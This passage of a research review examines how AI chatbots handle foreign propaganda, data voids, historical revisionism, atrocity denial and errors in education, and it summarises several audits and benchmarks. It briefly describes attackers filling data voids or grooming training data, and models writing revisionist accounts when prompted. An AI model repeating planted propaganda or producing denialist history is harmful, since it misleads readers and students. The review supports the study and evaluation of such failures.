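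The size of the rise is less certain, because each audit uses a new set of claims and some sets are harder than others. The June figures below come from NewsGuard (2025) and the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
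| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Non-answers fell steadily, but the rate of repeated falsehoods jumped by 15 points between July and August 2025. The drop in non-answers can explain at most five of those points. If NewsGuard had made its comparison a month earlier, it would have reported a rise of only two points, from 18% to 20%.

In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which again used ten claims. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May, but its public summary doesn't include a rate. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells AI developers FAILSafe, a product that supplies corrections of false claims.

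### Chatbots compared with search results

Few tests of AI answers put the same questions to ordinary search engines. The US broadcaster NPR did so with NewsGuard in July 2026 and published the results in August. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and left out malicious prompts.

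NewsGuard typed the 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with any AI summaries from the first three. It then asked three things about each AI answer:

- Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or, for a leading question, by challenging the premise?
- Did it analyse the premise or the sources accurately at any point?
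- Did it reach the right conclusion?

Three yeses made the answer a debunk, three noes a complete failure, and any mixture "muddled".

One of the leading questions was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, in June, and Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine. All the chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise, and Gemini added that the story came from a Russian disinformation campaign. A model could easily have supplied a motive instead, such as a claim that soldiers were hiding inside. An answer that gave only such motives would have been a complete failure. If it gave the motives first and mentioned at the end that Russia had fired the shells, it would have been muddled.

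Models did much worse when the Stanford researchers' questions changed small details of BBC stories, probably because a search finds fewer reliable reports on such details. News outlets around the world reported who had shelled a famous monastery, but only one page may contradict a small altered detail.

Overall, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the narrative at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed to do so on 18 of 120 pages (15%).

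Both standards were lenient. A page of search results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, even though a reader might never open that link. About 33 muddled chatbot answers did not count as failures in this comparison. For example, Meta AI said the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Le Point never reported this, and the claim came from a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a late caveat is better than none but may not help much.

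The search total also includes the Russian search engine Yandex. If Yandex accounted for half of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed on 10% of their pages, and the gap between 10% and 7% could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that chatbots with web access did at least as well as search engines on these questions. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools on subjects outside his expertise, though he recommends asking them to recheck the evidence.

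The 62 AI summaries that NPR collected did worse than either chatbots or ordinary search results, although they too debunked most of the narratives. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, and most of its summaries debunked the claim. Bing showed one for fewer than half, and most of those failed to debunk it. DuckDuckGo's results were in between. The poor overall result therefore reflects Bing's summaries more than Google's, which far more people see. Microsoft has since stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent it.

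Google objected that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and unlike normal use. It is right that the queries don't reflect normal use, which is true of any test that starts from known falsehoods, but their rarity doesn't explain why the summaries did worse than the links below them. The objection about context is partly fair for muddled answers, though links help only the readers who open them, and the Pew study found that very few do.

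### When reliable sources are scarce

*AI and Data Voids* (2025), by NewsGuard editor McKenzie Sadeghi, compares chatbots' answers about a widely reported event with their answers about an obscure claim. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages, and all but China's DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia. The obscure claim came from Russian state media, which reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in January 2025. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before the story spread, the name had appeared online almost only in connection with a 19th-century emigrant to America, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

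Hansen's name was a data void, meaning that a search for it returned the false story and little else. The model therefore had little to check the story against. NPR describes a working paper in which Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

Researchers disagree about how much of this problem propagandists create on purpose. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, and found that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard concluded that Russia was flooding the web with articles to influence AI models, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

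*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, found that chatbots supported false claims much less often, in only 21 of 416 answers (5%). On one day in April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, several times each, from Manchester and from Bern. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, almost always to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. Only four of those answers used the sites to support a false claim.

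The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. When others fail to replicate its results, NewsGuard generally replies that it tests claims while they are spreading, and that chatbots do better once corrections are online. That could explain part of the gap, since the second test came a month later. The two tests also covered different chatbots, so neither 33% nor 5% is a reliable general rate.

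The two explanations overlap, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that a single page controlled by an attacker can be enough to do this, as one blog post was for Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog championship. The Harvard journal's study is still evidence against the idea that the volume of propaganda alone has changed chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects.

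Fact-checks can fill some of these gaps. For *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, Wack and other researchers collected 2,268 responses from four leading models to 63 fabrications by eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true. The models rejected a story in 93% of responses if at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and in 76% if none had. These rates imply that these organisations had debunked only about three in ten of the fabrications.

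The 17-point difference may overstate the effect of fact-checks, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other journalists are also more likely to have covered. But the researchers found models echoing the wording of published corrections that were available when the models were trained, which suggests that fact-checks have some effect of their own.

### Asking before and after a fact-check

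A new rumour is in a data void for its first few days, even if reporters later cover it thoroughly. In February 2026, Full Fact, the British charity that ran the daily test of 22 questions, began a separate trial to test chatbots' answers during that time. Before publishing a fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They asked the same question again after the article appeared.

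In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its fact-checks were published and six after. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, but all answered correctly once the fact-check was online. Two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as genuine. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

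Full Fact reported 39 errors in August 2026 but not the number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate. About four in five of the errors before publication concerned pictures or videos, so the trial mainly tested whether chatbots can recognise fake or mislabelled images.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the apps that most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. This is a serious objection because the test consisted largely of pictures. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan, one Gemini model described the back of a bus and ChatGPT described a car boot sale, so they probably hadn't accessed the image. These answers were still wrong, and a chatbot that can't open a link should say so. But a user who uploads the picture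 may get a better answer.

Google also said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Two of the three models were from an older generation, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made several of the errors. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had published its corrections, which the website could then find, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered on the day a rumour began to spread.

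### The language of the question

The amount of reliable coverage can vary widely between languages. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found that they repeated a false claim or gave no answer for more than half of the prompts in Russian and in Chinese (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). Chatbots do not always do better in English. Desmarais cites a test by the French newspaper Les Echos in which the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English and 31% in French.

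Language also affects answers through the text that models learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this effect for China in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages that overlapped with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which is only 1.64% of the Chinese text but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of the material.

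The researchers then trained Llama 2, a small open model, further on such articles. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect, so the language alone doesn't explain the change. The original model said yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country.

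Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same influence. They put political questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance.

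The pattern extends beyond China. In a comparison of 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language than in English. Other differences between the countries could contribute to this correlation. The commercial models in the published study are old, but Waight and colleagues have repeated three of the six parts of their work on newer models, with similar results.

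These experiments measured how favourable answers were, not whether they were false. An answer can praise a government and leave out its critics without stating anything false, so a test that counts factual errors would not detect the slant. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested for this kind of slant in models that can also interpret images. Answers followed the Chinese state's framing 16% of the time when the prompt was in Chinese and 6% when it was in English. The models also refused slightly less often in Chinese, and a refusal might have led the user to look elsewhere.

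## Testing answers about history

A chatbot answering a question about history can get a fact wrong, misread the evidence, or give only one of several competing accounts. If someone asks who invented the radio, it might give the wrong year for Guglielmo Marconi's patent. It might treat the patent as proof that Marconi was first, although a patent only shows who applied for it. Or it might name Marconi and leave out Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours as the inventor. A test that only checks dates would detect the first of these problems but miss the other two.

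Most researchers who test AI answers about history use developer interfaces, apparently without web search, so their results may not match what people see in an app.

### Facts about past societies

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, tested seven models in August 2024. The questions came from the Seshat Global History Databank, which records what scholars know about more than 600 past societies, mostly from before the Industrial Revolution. Each question names a society, a period and a feature such as writing, and offers four answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent.

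"Inferred" means that direct evidence is missing or thin but indirect evidence supports one answer. As an invented example, if archaeologists have dug up inscribed tablets in a kingdom's ruins, writing was present. If they have found none, but a neighbour's records mention letters from the kingdom's ruler, writing is inferred present. A model therefore has to know what historians believe and what kind of evidence they have.

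GPT-4 Turbo did best, with a balanced accuracy of 46.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Balanced accuracy averages a model's scores on the four categories, so a model can't gain by always choosing the most common answer. When Hauser and colleagues scored only "present" and "absent", GPT-4o did best, at 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o got about 26% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on both versions, so the inferred categories were not the main difficulty.

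These models did worse on specialist detail than on general history. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.8% on a standard set of high school questions about world history. On the Seshat questions, its accuracy was lowest for Oceania (38%) and sub-Saharan Africa (43%), and only slightly higher for Europe (44%).

The 46% score is for models from 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for their successors. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (June 2026) reports that researchers had not systematically tested dedicated reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, on history.

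### A school-leaving exam

The leading models of 2026 get nearly full marks on school history. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history papers from the Matura, Poland's school-leaving exam. Most of the 112 questions come with a text, picture, map or table to interpret, and each paper ends with an essay. Each model answered every question three times, in Polish. The researchers marked the answers by the official scheme, and a trained examiner checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while students averaged 44.1%.

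The papers and their official answers are online, so the models may have been trained on some of them. But GPT-4o scored 85% on the 2025 paper, which students sat a year after OpenAI released the model, and 84% on the 2023 paper. Memorisation therefore probably explains little of its result.

Most of the difference between 46% and 96% comes from the questions. GPT-4o scored 44.7% on HiST-LLM and about 86% on the Polish exam, only about ten points behind the best models of 2026. A student's question about the causes of the First World War is much more like the exam questions than the Seshat ones.

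Six of the eight models did worse on Polish history than on the history of the rest of the world, by 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points. Grok 4, for example, scored 91.7% on Polish history and 97.6% on the rest of the world. The top two models showed almost no gap. The scores differed most on the twentieth century, especially on communist Poland.

Some of the hardest questions were about the order of events. One from 2025 gives extracts from three documents and asks which document is the oldest. A candidate has to recognise each document from its wording, work out its date and compare the three dates. If the extracts were from the *Nihil novi* act of 1505, the Union of Lublin of 1569 and the Henrician Articles of 1573 (stand-ins for the real documents), a model that failed would name all three correctly and then pick the Union of Lublin as the oldest. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 answered the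 real question correctly in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 did in one. The other four models never got it right, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest overall score on the exam.

A question from 2024 asks which of two extracts from a chronicle describes later events, and six of the eight models failed it every time. Trzoss and colleagues found that these models compared what the extracts described without considering who had written them and in what circumstances, although answering the question required reading them as historical sources. A student would find this mistake hard to notice, because every detail in the answer can be correct.

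Some essay topics present a claim that the candidate should dispute, such as that wars with Turkey did most to cause Poland's decline in the 17th century. GPT-5.4 argued for the claim in two-thirds of such essays, but this barely affected its marks. Essays on the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, and those on the right side averaged 14.69. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of sound judgement, though they are good evidence of fluent writing.

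### Research-level questions

GPT-4o does much worse on questions that a historian would have to research. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduces HistBench, a set of 414 questions involving 29 ancient and modern languages. Some require reading a manuscript or interpreting an image. With online search, GPT-4o answered 18.6% correctly, Grok 3 17.6% and DeepSeek-R1 15.0%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o tools for reading scanned text, translating and searching archives, its accuracy rose by about half, to 28.5%. The paper appeared in 2026, but all three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

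Newer models took a test on the examinations that selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. For Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, historians wrote 400 questions, such as how entry inspections prevented cheating under the Qing dynasty. They also wrote a checklist for each question, with 27 items on average. An AI judge decided which items an answer covered, and the score was

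(points earned − penalties for serious errors) ÷ points available

With the essay-writing tasks excluded, Qwen3-235B scored highest of the 18 models, at 28 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27, and GPT-5.2 with thinking scored 14.

The leading models lost most of their marks by leaving out points that the historians expected, and were seldom penalized for errors or hallucinations, so a score of 28 does not mean that 72% of what the model wrote was wrong. Someone who wanted a short explanation of the Qing inspections might have been satisfied with many of these answers.

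The models did worst where sources or scholars disagree. Most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for bringing conflicting views together, and the best met 23%. Models that received retrieved documents scored lower on average than models simply told to answer as a historian, because the document collections contained few good ancient sources and the search often returned irrelevant passages.

Gao and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge after its grades agreed most closely with historians' grades. It also came second among the models it graded, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning, but far behind historians with access to books at defining terms or setting out facts.

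### Events with a revisionist version

For some events, a government or a political movement promotes an account that contradicts the evidence. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) presents HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 such events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual and a revisionist summary. One event is the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which contaminated villages across a wide area. In the revisionist summary, it was a small industrial accident and the reports of radiation were rumours.

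The researchers turned each event into 11 tasks, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a fact-check. Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual summary. When asked for a museum label about the 1957 accident, one model replaced the real disaster with an invented dam burst that killed hundreds of people.

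In a second round, the prompts pushed for the revisionist version, for instance by asking the model to defend a country against false accusations.

| Model | Non-factual, neutral prompt | Non-factual, revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

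The last column, like NewsGuard's malicious prompts, shows how easily someone can get a model to write propaganda. The neutral prompts better indicate whether a curious reader would be misled.

Even with neutral prompts, models rarely endorsed the revisionist story. The judges found that only 0.8% of GPT-4.1 mini's non-factual responses and 4.2% of Mistral 7B's did so, or roughly 0.1% and 1.3% of all the responses these models gave. More often, a non-factual response softened or left out the worst facts, or presented both versions as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". A quarter of Qwen3-32B's non-factual responses acknowledged the core facts and had only small errors or mild hedging, so the headline rates somewhat overstate the problem.

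The rates also varied by task. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, speeches and debate arguments, and among the lowest for fact-checks and textbook chapters. A 280-character post has little room for detail, and a debate task requires arguments for both sides. Someone who asks a chatbot directly what happened is therefore probably at less risk than the average suggests.

Among countries with many events in the dataset, Guinea had the highest rate, at 38%, compared with 18% for China, 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union, and 11% for Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that training text mostly contains the factual version of well-documented crimes, such as those of Hitler and Stalin, while there is less English material on Guinea.

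These rates are very uncertain. All five models are small or mid-sized, and stronger ones may do better. One judge rated 8% of Grok 3 mini's neutral responses non-factual, while another rated 18% non-factual. No historians helped write the reference summaries. One of the five example entries in the paper dates Guinea's Cultural Revolution to 1960 in its title but to 1968 in its text.

A study that did use human experts also found that omission was the main problem. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir (2026) had experts score the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on sensitive topics in 15 countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers about historical memory and corruption averaged 3.98, slightly below the 4.13 for social policy. Scores were lowest for balance, which measures whether an answer includes all the relevant sides. For example, most chatbots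 correctly outlined Argentina's dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, but some handled the disputed number of its victims less carefully than others. On Peru's internal conflict, they tended to summarise the truth commission's findings and pay less attention to continuing disputes over how to teach and commemorate it. The experts' comments are more informative than the scores, because the gap between the two averages is small and the first category combines history with present-day corruption.

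### How the language of a question changes the account

People who ask AI models the same history question in different languages can get different answers. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages and collected almost 76,000 responses. Some questions were open, such as who invented the radio, and others asked which of two named candidates was responsible. A language model then recorded which people each response mentioned, and a second model agreed with it on 98% of these decisions.

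The table shows how often responses mentioned a person when the question was in the language of the country that claims the invention, and when it was in one of the other 11 languages.

| Person and invention | Language of the claim | Mentioned in that language | Mentioned in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov, radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
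| Alberto Santos-Dumont, aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci, telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers, aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |

The models mention the figures best known in the English-speaking world almost regardless of the language they are asked in. They mention other figures most reliably when asked in those figures' own languages. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because responses in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average. Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging as a check, because its main claimants are all associated with English, and found little or no effect of language for that invention.

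A Russian reader who learns about both Popov and Marconi is better informed than one who learns only about Marconi, so mentioning Popov is not an error. The problem is responses that leave out a rival claimant. Overall, only 4.6% of responses presented one person as the undisputed inventor, but the rate was 11.2% for open questions, which are closer to what people ask. For insulin, usually credited to Frederick Banting, the rate was 23.6% across both kinds of question, and many responses left out the Romanian scientist Nicolae Paulescu. Readers can reduce the risk by naming a rival in the question, but only if they already know there is one.

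The cause is probably the training text in each language, as in Waight and colleagues' work on state media. The length of a person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question did not account for the effect, so having more text about someone may not be enough to produce it. Because the models nearly always answered in the language of the question, the experiment can't separate the effect of asking in Russian from the effect of answering in Russian.

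*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 statements about matters that Romanians and their neighbours still argue over. The models had to answer only yes or no to each statement in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. On whether Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War, had a predominantly Romanian population in 1918, only 38% of the answers in Hungarian matched the most common answer across all models and languages. On whether Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were irrefutable, only 15% of the answers in Russian matched the most common answer.

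Part of this variation is chance. When Cocu and colleagues repeated each statement four times in the same language, the models gave the same answer every time in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. But random changes on that scale could not produce a figure as low as 15%. The models also sometimes answered yes and then gave a low number when asked to rate their agreement from 1 to 10.

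The format exaggerates the problem because the instructions forbade the answer "it depends". A careful historian would not give a one-word answer to several of the statements, such as that the Treaty of Trianon of 1920 was an injustice to the Hungarian population, because they are matters of judgement. Where the facts are clear, answers in different languages agreed almost perfectly, for instance on the statement that Ion Antonescu's regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania.

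### The Holocaust and other mass atrocities

Wrong answers about mass killings cause particular concern because they can support people who deny that the killings happened. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), written for UNESCO (the United Nations' agency for education and culture) and the World Jewish Congress, set out the dangers. ABC News' *AI could help spread false information on Holocaust, UNESCO report warns* describes fears that flawed programs would produce false claims by themselves and that deniers would deliberately use AI, for example to fake images of the period. According to IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, the paper also warned that models may learn from denial websites and invent events where their data has gaps. An app that let users chat with imitations of historical figures had already falsely claimed that Joseph Goebbels,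 the Nazi propaganda minister, tried to prevent violence against Jews.

Makhortykh, a researcher at the University of Bern, has also helped measure how often chatbots get such subjects wrong. These audits cover only written answers to direct questions. They don't test fake images, or show how many deniers use AI or whether anyone believes what it produces. The closest evidence on deliberate misuse comes from Ortu and colleagues, who found that AI models complied at a high rate when asked for revisionist accounts.

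*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) reports a September 2023 test of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard on 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. The researchers asked each chatbot every question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which produced 666 answers. Even the best combinations of chatbot and language were fully accurate only about half the time, and the worst, Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian, were fully accurate about 30% of the time or less. The chatbots did better on general questions about the Holocaust, and Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70% of those accurately in English. All three tended to struggle with less well-known events, such as the Lviv pogrom of 1941.

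Makhortykh and colleagues graded answers strictly. German forces and their helpers murdered about 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar in Kyiv in September 1941. ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000, which the researchers counted as only partly accurate. Invented details are more worrying. *Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine* (Bruns, 2026), a media researcher's notes on a talk by Makhortykh, reports that Bard added false details to more than half of its answers in all three languages, while the other two chatbots did so less than 20% of the time. These products have long since been replaced, so the figures describe early chatbots.

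*From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, including Makhortykh, 2025) tested later models on claims that deniers make. In November 2024 the researchers asked five models yes-or-no questions about the Holocaust, the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine), the Cambodian genocide and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. One question was whether Auschwitz used Zyklon B for disinfection and not for killing inmates. They asked each question in English and in one other relevant language.

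Of the 370 answers, 37 (10%) were wrong: two about the Holodomor, five about the Holocaust, ten about Rwanda and 20 about Cambodia. When the researchers repeated the test four months later, 96% of the yes-or-no answers were the same. The error rate was much lower than in the 2023 audit, but the two can't be compared directly because yes-or-no questions are easier than open ones. A program that always answered "no" would have got about three-quarters of these right.

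Some of the errors would not mislead anyone. When asked in German whether the estimate of around 80,000 victims at the Majdanek camp was exaggerated, Gemini said yes, on the grounds that the exact figure was 78,000. Most of the errors about Rwanda came from one question about whether a court had convicted Théoneste Bagosora of conspiracy to commit genocide. The court convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy.

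The answer key may also contain a mistake. The printed key gives "no" as the correct answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, but Ulloa and colleagues note elsewhere that a tribunal found the Khmer Rouge did. This is probably a misprint, since the models made only two errors on all the Cambodian questions in English.

The errors in Khmer, Cambodia's main language, are the most serious. Eighteen of the 55 answers in Khmer were wrong (33%), compared with two of 45 in English (4%). The models evidently had much of the right information but did not give it in Khmer, which accounts for only about 0.1% of web content. At least six of the 18 errors came from Mixtral, which left answers blank or wrote nonsense such as "Angkor Wat". Other answers were fluent but false. Llama, for example, wrote that the Vietnamese had carried out the genocide, which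 shifts the blame away from the Khmer Rouge. A Cambodian student who asked in Khmer could have received that answer, though the same model would probably have answered correctly in English.

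## Testing answers used in schools and universities

Most students now use chatbots for their work. By mid-2025, 84% of US high school students had used generative AI for schoolwork, according to a College Board survey cited by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*. In a British survey from December 2024, 88% of full-time undergraduates had used generative AI for their studies.

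A wrong answer can do more harm to a student than to someone reading the news. News readers often have some idea of what is plausible and may hear the right version later, but students ask because they don't yet know the subject, so they have little to check the answer against. Students also need to remember the answer and build on it. If a chatbot gives a beginner the wrong definition of a statistical term, the beginner may misread results for the rest of the course and not find out until the exam.

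### Whether learners notice planted errors

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 177 college students and adult learners. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics the participants were studying. Participants worked through practice problems with the chatbot, which they could ask anything, an online textbook and a search engine. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

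Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), published by the institute where Li works. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right.

Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button, so the share who noticed could be higher than 15%. But scores would not have fallen by half if most people had worked out the right answer for themselves. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more. The drop applies only to problems where the chatbot made an error, so a student whose chatbot is usually right would lose much less over a whole course.

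Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help people who know little about the topic or are wrong about it. Others assumed the chatbot knew better because it sounded confident. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and participants who knew less about statistics had larger drops in their scores when the chatbot made errors. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because they divide 177 people into small groups.

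In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter answers helped learners spot logical errors. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led people to adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on how much they learned.

### Errors that models make on their own

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make themselves. Yi and colleagues recorded unplanted errors in a randomised trial with 318 university students, who studied either the programming language Python or game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices. After a 40-minute lesson, the students did an assignment, reviewed the material and took an exam. Two-thirds could use GPT-4o until the exam began.

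GPT-4o made almost no mistakes on the Python assignment. In game theory, it was accurate on the easy questions but much less accurate on the medium and hard ones. Students corrected its wrong answers mostly on the easy questions, where they usually did so after GPT-4o gave a correct answer in a later reply. On hard questions, they almost never corrected an error on their own. The researchers classified only 24 of the 158 game theory students with access to GPT-4o as correcting its errors.

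The students also rejected some correct answers, more often on the harder questions, so they were not simply gullible but unable to tell which answers to doubt. By the last game theory problem, more than 80% were asking for or using an answer before seriously attempting it themselves. The trial paid bonuses partly for speed, which probably encouraged this. Students who had used GPT-4o nevertheless finished the session less worried about inaccurate AI answers than when they started.

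Students who tried a problem first, questioned a reply or corrected an error did better in the exam than those who copied answers. But the students chose how to use GPT-4o, and those who began with more relevant knowledge more often chose the careful methods, so the comparison can't show that these methods caused the higher marks. Yi and colleagues also tested newer models on the assignment questions. These models generally made fewer errors in game theory, so a student today would probably see fewer errors in the same lesson.

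### When learners do notice

One experiment found that people could learn even from feedback that always contained errors. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four versions of an online mathematics tutor. The versions gave accurate AI-written feedback, feedback with errors half the time, feedback that always contained errors, or no feedback. Learners answered the same test questions before and after using the tutor.

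Both the group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback always contained errors improved more than the group with no feedback. The group that always received errors also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than the group without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that its members noticed the errors and learned by thinking them through. The group whose feedback contained errors half the time had no statistically significant gain. Errors may be harder to notice when a tutor makes them only some of the time, but with about 63 people in each group this is weak evidence.

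The subject may also explain why these learners did better than those in the statistics experiment. Someone who doubts a calculation can redo it, but a beginner can't work out what a technical term means by reasoning alone.

Learners also do much better when someone asks them to judge an answer. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four physics problems with answers from GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong answers, though they rejected 21.1% of the right ones. They had all taken a relevant course or were taking one, and their only task was to judge the answers. The participants in the statistics experiment were trying to learn the material and finish problems at the same time, which is much closer to ordinary homework. Students who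 used AI more often were somewhat worse at judging the answers, but with only four questions, this is weak evidence.

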